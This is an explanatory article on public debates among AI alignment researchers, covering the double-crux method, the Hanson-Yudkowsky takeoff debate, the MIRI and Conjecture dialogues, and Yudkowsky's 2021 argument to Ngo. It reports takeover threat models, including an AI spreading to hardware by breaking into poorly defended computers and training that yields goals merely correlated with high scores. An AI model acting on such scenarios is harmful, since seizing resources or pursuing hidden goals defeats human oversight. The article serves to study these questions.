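# Published debates and dialogues between AI alignment researchers, and the disagreements they revealed

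## What is a crux, and why do researchers' cruxes go unwritten?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Alignment researchers worry mainly about what would happen if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI) without knowing how to control it. An AGI is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers have long disagreed about how hard AGI will be to control and how much time and warning people will get.

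Much of the disagreement concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect a hard takeoff, or "foom", so abrupt that one system could quickly overtake the rest of the world. They often point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next. Gradualists expect that before very powerful AI arrives, slightly weaker AI will already have had very large effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known advocate of hard takeoff. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the best-known gradualist.

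Both camps made their conclusions public early but shared many of their reasons only in private conversation. Outsiders had to guess what the disagreement rested on, which researchers in this circle call its crux.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a belief that would change your answer to a disputed question if you changed your mind about it. A double crux is a claim that the two sides disagree about and that is a crux for both. The terms come from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. Duncan Sabien, a CFAR instructor, explained them publicly in an essay on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the alignment debate takes place (Sabien (2017), *Double crux*).

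The essay's example is school uniforms. Suppose one parent thinks middle school students should wear them and another thinks they shouldn't. If the first parent asks herself why, she may find that she expects uniforms to make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The second parent thinks this is wishful thinking. Each then considers whether being wrong about this would change their mind about uniforms. If she would stop supporting uniforms that did nothing about class distinctions, and he would accept uniforms that did, they have found a double crux, a question about the effects of uniforms that underlies their disagreement about school policy.

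Call the policy claim A and the claim about class distinctions B. She believes A and B, and accepts that if B is false, A is false. He believes neither, and accepts that if B is true, A is true. Once each grants the other's conditional, they agree that A is true if and only if B is. They still disagree about both claims, but evidence that settles B will now settle A too. CFAR treats this as progress even before anyone has looked for the evidence, because the two now share a belief about how the world works. If B is too vague to test, they look for a claim C that B depends on, and repeat the process until they reach something they could research. It also helps to operationalise the claim, or restate it as a question that observable events will settle. "Uniforms make students feel better about themselves" is a start, but a prediction that bullying will fall by a stated amount would be better.

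In an ordinary argument, someone who wants to win has a reason to hide which belief their position depends on, since an opponent who knows it can attack it directly. In the handbook chapter *Double Crux*, Sabien describes a debater who hides the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points and hopes the other side will waste its time on the rest.

Even a candid person may have no crux to offer. CFAR's essay allows for someone with about eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support their conclusion. Refuting three would not change the person's mind, but refuting a fourth would. None of the eight is a crux by the strict definition, and explaining the position requires writing out all of them. Several of the researchers in the alignment debates seem to have held views structured roughly like this.

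Sabien calls the handbook chapter preliminary and notes that the technique has not been formally studied. One reader of the chapter complained that people who use it introspect when they should be reading. The reader compared them to two people with no medical training who try to find the crux of whether a surgeon is cutting correctly but never open a textbook. Researchers arguing about AI systems that nobody had yet built were in a harder position because they had no textbook to consult on many of their questions.

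### The main records

The first long public exchange took place in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thousands of blog readers watched the economist Robin Hanson debate Yudkowsky on whether AI would arrive gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did. The largest collection is MIRI's chat logs from 2021. It opens with a conversation between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo and closes with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), in which Rohin Shah argues against Yudkowsky.

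| Date | Record | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate takeoff | Blog posts and replies |
| February 2018 | Christiano and the research group AI Impacts argue for gradualism | Two separate essays |
| April 2019 | A LessWrong reader asks for rebuttals of those essays | Forum question with answers |
| Late 2021 to March 2022 | MIRI conversations: Yudkowsky and colleagues with Ngo, Christiano, Shah and others | Chat logs with later comments |
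| December 2022, published 2023 | Conjecture discussions: Christiano with Gabriel Alfour, Shah with Connor Leahy | Two-hour written chats with summaries |
| 2023 onward | LessWrong dialogues | Exchanges that two or more users write together on the site |

There are also recorded interviews and live debates with some of the same people. Researchers continued to talk during the ten years between the first two rows, but most of those conversations have no public record.

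### The rebuttal that did not come

The 2018 essays by Christiano and AI Impacts were well received, but for more than a year nobody who held the opposing hard-takeoff view published a full answer. On 21 April 2019 a LessWrong reader asked whether they had missed something, whether nobody had found the time, or whether the subject was too hard to explain. The reader added that the longer the essays went unanswered, the less weight the hard-takeoff view deserved from people who had only expert opinion to go by.

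Rob Bensinger, who handled much of MIRI's communication, replied that MIRI's people were the most prominent advocates of the view but had not had time to write a thorough response. He explained that MIRI was trying to minimise the time its researchers spent on anything except its technical research, and that "our views have a lot of pieces to articulate". He listed a couple of the pieces, including a suspicion that the world already had more than enough computing hardware for AGI, and warned that the list was neither detailed nor complete. He also asked readers not to take the silence as agreement with Christiano. When someone later asked for news, he said there was still no long reply.

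Only fragments existed in the meantime. In 2018 Bensinger posted *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, a few paragraphs from Yudkowsky and from Nate Soares, then MIRI's director. Soares thought the key question was whether improvement in early AGI would come from existing systems climbing their curves or from new systems that start on much steeper ones. Until then the dispute had been about whether progress would be discontinuous. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she had meant jumps between one system and the next all along. This short exchange revealed that the two sides had been writing about "discontinuity" for months without establishing that they meant the same thing by it.

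Other people tried to supply the missing arguments. Lukas Gloor wrote several pages of arguments for a hard takeoff, but began by saying he did not know whether they resembled the cruxes of its actual proponents. He hoped that readers who found his sketch weak would not count it against the view. The lack of a document from the proponents was already affecting what people worked on. Another commenter, who had also been waiting for a reply, reported doing most of their work on the premise of continuous takeoff because they had no model of their own that predicted a fast one.

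Yudkowsky's detailed answer to Christiano appeared as a chat log in late 2021, more than three and a half years after the essay it addressed. This fits Bensinger's account fairly well, since typing to one informed opponent takes much less effort than writing an essay that anticipates every opponent's objections.

When MIRI began to release the logs, a reader asked why nothing of the kind had happened sooner. Bensinger said he was not sure why nobody had tried publishing chat logs before, but he explained why MIRI had talked so little with others. Its predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had made such exchanges a top priority until 2012. After that the organisation turned towards research, and from 2018 to 2020 it "mostly disappeared" into it. Leaders in effective altruism, the charitable movement that funds much of this work, were eager in those years to spend a lot of time comparing views.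 MIRI declined because it judged that it had already made the easy gains from such talks and that further gains would take much more effort.

Another commenter guessed that such conversations often depend on details people are nervous about stating in public, such as hints about how to build more powerful systems, and that MIRI may have come to think showing its pessimism publicly was worth that risk. The commenter added that perhaps nobody had thought of having them in public, because people could talk in person and that seemed better. These explanations are compatible, and the exchange doesn't show how much each one mattered.

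### Talk is cheaper than posting

Some of MIRI's reasons were specific to MIRI, but the lack of public writing was more widespread. *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, written in 2019 after a retreat with many alignment researchers, reports that the vast majority of them posted little or nothing on LessWrong or its specialist sister site, the Alignment Forum. Its author had not had the chance to ask them why, so the post lists guesses: harsh criticism, downvotes, the feeling of losing when the other person gets more upvotes, the work of writing, and the risk of leaving a public record of being wrong.

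In the thread, Shah described how he and another researcher, who posts as TurnTrout, had once moved from a public comment exchange to private messages. He estimated that they reached the same level of shared understanding about five times faster in private. He attributed this mainly to getting replies in real time, and less to privacy and the short-message format. In private he could state his claims baldly and explain only the ones his partner disputed, whereas readers of a public comment expect depth and justification for every claim.

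This is close to a recipe for finding a crux, but the same features make the result useless to anyone else. Even Shah doubted that he would understand the conversation if he reread it two months later. He did post a distillation, a shorter and clearer version for other readers, but writing one is extra work for people who already know what they learned. Someone in the thread proposed hiring a secretary to take notes, whom researchers could also blame for anything that later looked foolish. Someone objected that anyone able to summarise such a conversation well would soon have more important things to do.

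Others in the thread mentioned reputation. One wrote that hasty comments contain errors that readers would be less forgiving of than listeners. Another thought the audience compared every post with the work of the forum's most polished essayists. Another deterrent, according to Shah, was that the forum's readers held a set of assumptions he did not share. He called these assumptions "viewpoint X" and associated them with a focus on extremely superintelligent systems and explicit mathematical goals. He classed all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, as coming from this viewpoint.

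All of this testimony is weakened by its source, since the people who explained in a forum thread why researchers avoid the forum were themselves forum users. The majority who stayed away might have given other reasons. Academics outside the forums, for instance, had careers to consider. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* noted that candidates for professorships still kept quiet about long-term AI safety because the broader AI community regarded its concerns as fringe.

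Bensinger later argued that heavily edited writing tends to replace the real causes of a belief with reasons that are more respectable and easier to communicate, which leaves people confused about their own cruxes. He wanted exchanges more like conversations between colleagues at a conference. His opponent replied that vague hunches and first impressions have downsides too, especially on important and uncertain subjects, and would have been more excited by additional theory from MIRI than by additional dialogues. Both points seem right about different readers, since a log is better evidence of what someone believes and why, while a finished paper is easier to check.

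### The Conjecture discussions

At the end of 2022, Conjecture, an alignment startup in London, set out to remove most of these obstacles at once. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded the company that year. It took the MIRI conversations as its model and invited people from across the field to debate its staff. Conjecture's *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* lists the organisations it approached: OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building advanced AI; the funders Open Philanthropy and FTX Future Fund; and the research groups ARC and MIRI. Conjecture also invited some independent researchers, but gave priority to staff at the AI companies.

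The design addressed both the effort involved and the risk of embarrassment. The two sides first agreed on topics, with "How hard is Alignment?" as the default. They then wrote to each other live for about two hours in a private Slack channel. Where possible, a moderator helped them identify their cruxes, kept the conversation moving and summarised the points of contention. Conjecture would prepare the transcript and a summary for publication. Before publication, participants could clarify their statements, remove anything they thought dangerous to spread or bad for public relations, or veto it entirely. Conjecture added the veto specifically for people at AI companies, who expected their leadership and communications teams to examine every public statement.

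Christiano still knew little about Alfour's views when their discussion began on 11 December 2022, although they had exchanged lists of topics by email. Christiano, who had been debating pessimists for years, opened by saying that Alfour probably knew his views better than he knew Alfour's. He had a vague sense that Alfour was very pessimistic and could only guess why.

Most of the people Conjecture contacted were very interested in taking part. Many then checked with their employers and reported that they could not get approval to share their positions publicly, despite the editing rights and the veto. Four discussions went ahead, with people from ARC, DeepMind and OpenAI and the independent researcher John Wentworth. After the OpenAI discussion, OpenAI strongly advised its employee not to publish it, and Conjecture withheld it.

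Conjecture promised the Christiano and Wentworth discussions "shortly" and described the DeepMind one as awaiting approval. Christiano's came out in February 2023. The DeepMind discussion followed on 1 May 2023, nearly five months after it took place, as *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023). Wentworth's seems never to have appeared. In June 2026 the LessWrong page for the series, *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (Miotti, 2023), still listed only the retrospective and the other two discussions, and the article list on Conjecture's own website did not include Wentworth's in September 2025 either. There is no public explanation, and no particular reason to suspect a veto, since it may be that nobody got round to cleaning up the transcript.

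The refusals are good evidence that employers restrain their staff, but weaker evidence of why. Conjecture did not say which organisations had refused. It also conceded that its standing in the field was too low to win enough support, so a better-known host might have done better. Shah, for example, had already argued with Yudkowsky at length in the MIRI logs. A commenter on the retrospective suspected that the refusals came more from nervous lawyers and personnel departments than from real concern about leaking technical secrets. Conjecture paused the project, citing the time it took and its disappointment at the resistance.

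Researchers can also face restraints after they leave a company. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked at least some employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and that secrecy clauses covered the agreements themselves (Habryka, *Habryka's Shortform Feed*). He was relying on private information that he could not share, so outsiders cannot check how many people signed. Such an agreement would let a former employee discuss takeoff in general, but could well stop them from explaining why a particular company's safety plan will fail, which is often where the crux lies.

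### A selected sample

The published debates are therefore a poor guide to how opinion in the field divides, for example between optimists and pessimists. They over-represent people who enjoy arguing in writing and people whose employers let them speak, or who have no employer to ask. Staff at the companies that build the most capable systems are under-represented, though their reasons arguably matter most. Only two of the four discussions that Conjecture held are public.

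Published dialogues may also leave out some of what was said. The MIRI logs are unusually complete because the editors fixed little more than typos and a few confusing sentences. During review of the Conjecture transcripts, however, participants could remove whatever seemed risky. If such a transcript contains no technical argument for a claim, a reader cannot tell whether the speaker lacked one or thought it unwise to publish.

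Some cruxes may be missing because nobody managed to put them into words, and publishing more transcripts would not have helped much with that. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the question-and-answer session that followed the logs, one commenter attributed the disagreement with Yudkowsky to different underlying attitudes to high-level abstractions, "which are hard to pin down (let alone resolve)".

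Silence should be interpreted with particular caution. The reader who asked for rebuttals in 2019 had a sensible rule, which was to trust one side's experts less if they kept failing to answer. The rule works when answering takes little effort and the experts are free to do it. MIRI's researchers found that it took a lot of effort, and many of the people Conjecture invited were not free to answer. Yudkowsky did reply in 2021, and his earlier silence had not been a concession.

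## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world. Both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they posted in turn and replied to each other in the comments. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. MIRI later collected the exchange in an ebook of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which also includes a summary by Kaj Sotala and the transcript of an in-person debate from 2011.

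On 18 November Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Two weeks later Yudkowsky called a fast, local jump in capability "likely", so the gap was probably wider than those figures suggest.

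Hanson and Yudkowsky had trouble getting the argument started. Yudkowsky wanted to lay out his premises one at a time and settle any dispute about each before moving on. Hanson wanted to hear the main argument first, so that he could challenge only the premises that mattered to it. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's case before Yudkowsky had stated it in full, and Yudkowsky replaced the summary with his own. Yudkowsky later summarised Hanson's expectations, and warned that he might be criticising a straw man.

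### Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky began with what he called optimisation power, the ability to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. Jumbling the parts of a car at random will almost never produce anything that can carry you anywhere, so a process that reliably produces cars is doing a great deal of optimisation. Natural selection also optimises, but it can only try small variations on what already exists, so it needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. A human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

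Yudkowsky next argued from human evolution. Selection pressure on our ancestors' brains seems to have been roughly constant, and the brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Human brains are only about three times as large as you would expect in a primate of our size, and humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, yet people build things that chimpanzees cannot understand. Yudkowsky concluded that the search for better brain designs had not met sharply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees was far too little evidence for this.

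Yudkowsky's next argument was about feedback. Evolution builds better animals, but the animals rarely change how evolution works. Scientists make discoveries that help with further discoveries, but they keep the same kind of brain. An AI that could do AI research could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, then use the better algorithms to look for the next improvement. He compared this to reinvesting the interest from a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total return rises in a straight line, but if you buy more bonds with it, the return compounds. Human knowledge was already growing roughly exponentially with fixed brains, so he expected faster growth once the brains could improve as well.

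Yudkowsky did not think feedback was enough by itself. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code. If this makes it 20% faster, it may find a few more savings in the time it has gained, but on a simple assumption the total gain levels off at 25%. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, went further because it could modify its own rules of thumb and the rules it used for modifying them. It won a championship in a space-battle game and then ran out of useful changes to make.

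Yudkowsky therefore predicted that a self-improving AI would stall unless it passed some threshold, beyond which each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement and progress would explode. He thought a takeoff at a pace people could comfortably follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He expected programmers to improve an AI through ordinary research until it understood AI theory about as well as they did, and then it would take over the work.

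Hardware could make the jump larger. The brains of early humans' ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold. An AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting it or breaking into badly defended computers. Chips also perform billions of steps per second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second.

All of this would make a takeoff fast, but Hanson objected mainly to the idea that it would be local. Yudkowsky replied that it would be hard to transfer what one AI system learned to another. The AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that developers almost never transferred learned content between them. A system could easily use an improvement to its own code, but the improvement would be hard to sell to a rival, and people could not install it in their own heads. So the gains would build up inside one system, over weeks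 or hours, until it could outdo everyone else combined.

Yudkowsky also used his analysis to rule out some outcomes. In one, an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In another, programmers push an AI smoothly past the human level without it ever gaining insight into its own workings and undergoing an intelligence explosion.

### Hanson's case for shared growth

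Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep improving them in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers would help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the project, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the example missed the point, because a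 mouse can't design a better mouse. He wrote that things might have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson based his broader forecast on the history of growth. He counted perhaps four times when a much faster kind of growth had appeared with little warning: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern held, another would come within about a century. The change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. He expected many people and firms to share in the acceleration.

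His reason was that useful information leaks. Early humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees had no way to copy the genes behind a better brain. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. Hanson asked why AIs would not be more like the farmers, and Yudkowsky's claim about incompatible designs was his answer. Much of the dispute was therefore about how easily improvements to AI would leak. One project might stay far ahead if they leak as poorly as genes do between species, but it can't if they leak as easily as farming did.

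Leaks matter less if one discovery is worth more than everything rivals can copy. Hanson thought such discoveries were rare. In a 2010 post he mocked the opposite view by imagining a "city-ularity", in which geniuses find a deep theory of cities, use it to design one that everybody wants to live in, and spend the profits conquering the world. Nobody fears this, he wrote, because cities work well when people get many details right. He thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody ever knows enough to redesign one from scratch.

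The two men drew opposite lessons from EURISKO. Yudkowsky thought it had failed because it lacked insight into the problems it was searching. Lenat, its creator, concluded that AI programs learned slowly because they had too little knowledge, and started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found Lenat's conclusion plausible. If accumulated content matters more than architecture, a new design gives its owner much less of an advantage, and a takeoff driven by better designs becomes less likely. Yudkowsky considered Cyc's knowledge fake. He argued that a chimpanzee, whose brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, can be trained to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France" without knowing that Paris is the capital of France.

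Hanson thought the first human-level machines would probably be brain emulations, detailed computer copies of particular people's brains. He expected dozens of groups to try to build one once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner would be ahead by about a year at most, and would then have to cut costs through many small improvements while its rivals did the same. He thought the leader might earn trillions of dollars but would not rule the world.

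Shulman attacked this scenario, arguing that a project with the first affordable emulations could copy its own best engineers, run them at high speed and set them to work on cheaper emulations. In his equation, the knowledge gained so far, *s*, grows at the rate *h* · *e*, where *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Since *e* rises with *s*, each gain in knowledge speeds up the next. Shulman added that a government would probably seize any firm that got this far, and could then give it a large share of the country's computers. Miller expected the United States and China to race, and to take risks with safety to win.

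Hanson was unimpressed by both guest posts. He replied that a profitable product makes you richer, but other rich people can invest in research too. He added that a firm that uses its own emulations gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. Shulman answered that the leader would get far more research for its money than anyone else, as long as it kept the design secret. On politics, Hanson said Shulman was assuming that everybody would prepare for total war, and called some of his comments "crazy paranoid rants".

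### A toy growth model

A small model helps to separate the claims about speed from the claims about who gets ahead. It is only an illustration, and neither man proposed it. Let *I* be the capability of whatever is doing the improving, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = 0.1 · I^k

with time in years. The exponent *k* sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. The last column of the table adds a second project that starts 10% ahead of the first, and shows how many times more capable it is after nine years if neither learns anything from the other.

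| k | I after 5 years | I after 9 years | I after 10 years | Leader relative to rival after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | diverges | 11 |

With *k* = 0.5, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. With *k* = 1, capability doubles about every seven years. With *k* = 2, it doubles after five years, reaches ten times its starting value after nine, and goes to infinity at year ten. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so some limit would stop the growth first.

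Yudkowsky's scenario requires *k* to stay above 1 from the first useful self-improvement until the AI is far beyond any human. It also requires *I* to stand for one project's capability, with little outside help and few leaks. Under these conditions, a 10% head start becomes an elevenfold lead.

Hanson's account fits *k* = 1, with *I* standing for the capability of the whole economy. A new era of growth changes the 0.1 but not the exponent. For *I* to double every month, the 0.1 would have to rise to about 8.3. That would be a dramatic change, but it wouldn't give anyone a growing relative lead. Hanson could also accept *k* = 2 for the world as a whole, because if projects copy one another quickly enough, they all accelerate together and none of them takes over.

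The model also gives some reason to doubt the keyhole argument. Exact exponential growth does require *k* to be exactly 1, which looks like a coincidence, but a value near 1 can look like ordinary growth for a long time. With *k* = 1.1, the model reaches 2.87 after ten years, close to the 2.72 for *k* = 1, and doesn't diverge until year 100. Yudkowsky, however, was thinking of several stacked feedback loops, which could magnify small differences. He also warned that nobody could really describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these.

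Hanson distrusted the mathematics for a different reason. In *What Core Argument?*, written near the end of the exchange, he pointed out that any two things that speed each other up will grow to infinity in a model that leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. Real economies contain dozens of such loops, which together usually produce exponential growth.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

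Five years later, Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a research problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what return an agent gets from using its thinking to become better at thinking. The agent could invest in more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. He allowed it to be a single AI or a well-coordinated group, which separates the question of how large the returns are from who receives them.

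He started from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. The reaction dies down if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. Physicists also write this average as *k*, but it is a multiplication factor, not the exponent in the toy model. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

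It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had reached a multiplication factor of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each cycle takes can therefore matter as much as how much each cycle adds. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories could improve much more slowly than one that can rewrite its software in an afternoon.

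Yudkowsky set out three positions on this scale. In an "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below one. Suppose *w* units of work improve the AI by only the natural logarithm of *w*. With *w* = 1,000, the first round gives a gain of about 6.91. Reinvesting that gain adds less than 0.01 to the total, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this world, people could build an artificial John von Neumann, but it would not be worth the expense.

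In an "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above one, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up, but each system contributes only a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky thought this was roughly Hanson's view, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Yudkowsky himself expected an "intelligence explosion", in which the factor is well above one and the cycles are short.

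He then proposed that each side write down its curve for returns on investment and state which curves it thought history had already ruled out, using evidence such as human evolution, the improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. This was closer to Hanson's way of working than most of what Yudkowsky had written in 2008, when he said it had never occurred to him that his view should produce quantitative predictions. The paper gave the two sides a useful common question, but it left the curves as an open problem, with no agreed way to solve it.

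### Tested abstractions or new ones

Both men noticed early on that they disagreed about methods as well as about AI. On 18 November Hanson traced the disagreement to "what sorts of abstractions we rely on", and to how much each of them relied on his own analysis. An abstraction here groups different things by what they have in common, so you can use what you know about some to infer something about the rest. Hanson took his from the study of economic growth and innovation, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking them against data and one another. Yudkowsky had worked out many of his own, and few other people had used them.

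Hanson's rule was to test a theory on something familiar before applying it to something remote, because theories about remote things are easy to invent but hard to check. He applied this rule to Yudkowsky's theory in June 2008, before the main debate. If, as Yudkowsky held, changes to the optimising process itself matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with inventions like culture, writing and science. But the jumps that came with humans, farming and industry looked similar in size, and Hanson found it implausible that writing had caused farming.

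Yudkowsky replied that growth in population or output was the wrong thing to measure. A wolf that hunts better may eat more of the available prey, so evolution improves the wolf while the number of wolves falls. The wolf example is fair, but his argument left few ways for historical data to contradict his theory. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to.

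Yudkowsky responded that past trends are reliable only while their causes stay the same. Improvements in computer chips had depended on human engineers thinking at human speed. If the engineers thought a million times faster, the old trend would be a poor guide. He trusted a rough argument about causes more than an exact extrapolation. He wrote that you can predict Socrates will die of hemlock either because other people did or because you know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method works for something that has never happened before. He called it a "flabbergasting notion" to treat Engelbart's mouse and a redesigned brain as two cases of the same thing.

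Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson met his own standard. Hanson's paper on economic growth with machine workers used one of the simplest standard models and treated cheaper machines as additional labour. Yudkowsky objected that it did not consider minds that think faster than people. He argued that having a hundred times as many researchers is not equivalent to having researchers who each think a hundred times faster, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. Hanson answered that economists normally start with a single quantity for labour that covers the number of workers, hours, speed and training, but he accepted that a model could treat research differently.

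This was probably Yudkowsky's best reply. Applying a well-tested model to a new kind of worker still requires assumptions that the testing did not cover. But this doesn't make Yudkowsky's own assumptions any safer. Both men were extrapolating, and Hanson's method made it easier for other people to see where.

The failure to agree bothered Hanson and Yudkowsky more than it would have bothered most people, because both held that two rational people who know each other's opinions and respect each other's reasoning should not keep disagreeing. On 10 December Yudkowsky wrote *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, about why aspiring rationalists might still differ after trading arguments. In an earlier comment, he had suggested that he and Hanson saw the problem from such different angles that each found it more obvious that the other was wrong than that the other was reasoning well.

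They debated again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had, and Hanson disagreed. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson considered this a win of sorts but gave it little weight because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. Twenty fewer votes were cast the second time, so the shift may partly reflect who chose to vote.

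After the debate, Hanson narrowed the disagreement to a key question, which was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking were. If a few big ones remained, a team that found one might build an AI that was better at finding the next. Hanson expected many small ones, and thought most of what makes a mind capable is its knowledge of particular subjects. This question is the closest the exchange came to a double crux, since AI research could in principle settle it.

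Hanson's position had hardly changed by 2014, when he wrote the last post that *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a wiki entry by Dai and Crowley, includes in its history of the dispute. He still expected machines to become better than people at nearly every mental task, but still could not believe that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would go within weeks from losing to a single human to beating everyone.

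## What did Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2021?

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky began debating how hard it would be to control a powerful AI. Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult. But he doubted that people would have to solve that problem themselves, because he expected weaker AIs to eventually do most of the alignment work.

### How the conversations were made

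Ngo and Yudkowsky debated by text in private Discord channels that MIRI had set up. They met on 5, 8 and 14 September, each time for two stretches of roughly ninety minutes or more. Soares moderated, calling breaks, asking for paraphrases and suggesting where to pick up next time. Others, including Carl Shulman and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, read the logs and commented.

Between sessions, Ngo summarised both positions in shared documents, and Yudkowsky corrected the wording in the margins. In one summary, Ngo described him as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to lying down and dying, and accepted the wording only after Ngo added "on our current trajectory".

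Bensinger published the edited logs in *2021 MIRI Conversations* between November 2021 and February 2022, and Matthew Graves helped format them. The editors moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited, but cut nothing of substance. Soares had offered to strike out sensitive passages, but Yudkowsky was reluctant because the rest of the debate would make less sense without them.

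Yudkowsky arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, and often addressed those sticking points before the question Ngo had asked. When he reread the log in November, he thought this made him look evasive. He also asked readers not to present any single point as his main idea, since he spent the most time on whatever the other person doubted. The argument he gave Ngo is therefore only part of his case for pessimism.

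### Yudkowsky's argument in four steps

1. Someone must perform a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone from later destroying the world with AI. Yudkowsky guessed that, even if things went well, only a few groups would have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have code that could destroy the world if somebody turned up its intelligence. He knew of nothing that humans could do about this unaided, so the first groups would have to use their AGI.

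2. A pivotal act needs a plan that comes from a powerful search over outcomes. Yudkowsky calls this kind of search consequentialism, and does not mean the ethical theory. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal may take a long and complicated series of actions, and something has to work out which series will lead there.

3. Training tends to produce this search without fixing what the search is for. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network little by little so that it scores better. Yudkowsky thought that on hard enough problems gradient descent would find general methods before it found a separate trick for each subproblem. But the goal that ends up inside the system may be something that merely went along with high scores in training. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and few people have that as their explicit aim.

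4. The safeguards that people propose either leave the AI too weak for a pivotal act or fail once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky said that if you could save the world with a rock, he could build you a very safe rock.

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules and use them to melt every GPU, the type of chip that most advanced AI runs on. He meant it to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take, not as a proposal. He thought it would be easier to align an AI to carry out a different act, which he didn't name and which was also politically unacceptable.

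The search in the second step can be written as a formula. Let *a* be a possible series of actions, *o* an outcome, P(*o*|*a*) the probability that *a* leads to *o*, and U(*o*) the score of that outcome. The search looks for the *a* that gives the largest value of

Σ P(o|a) · U(o)

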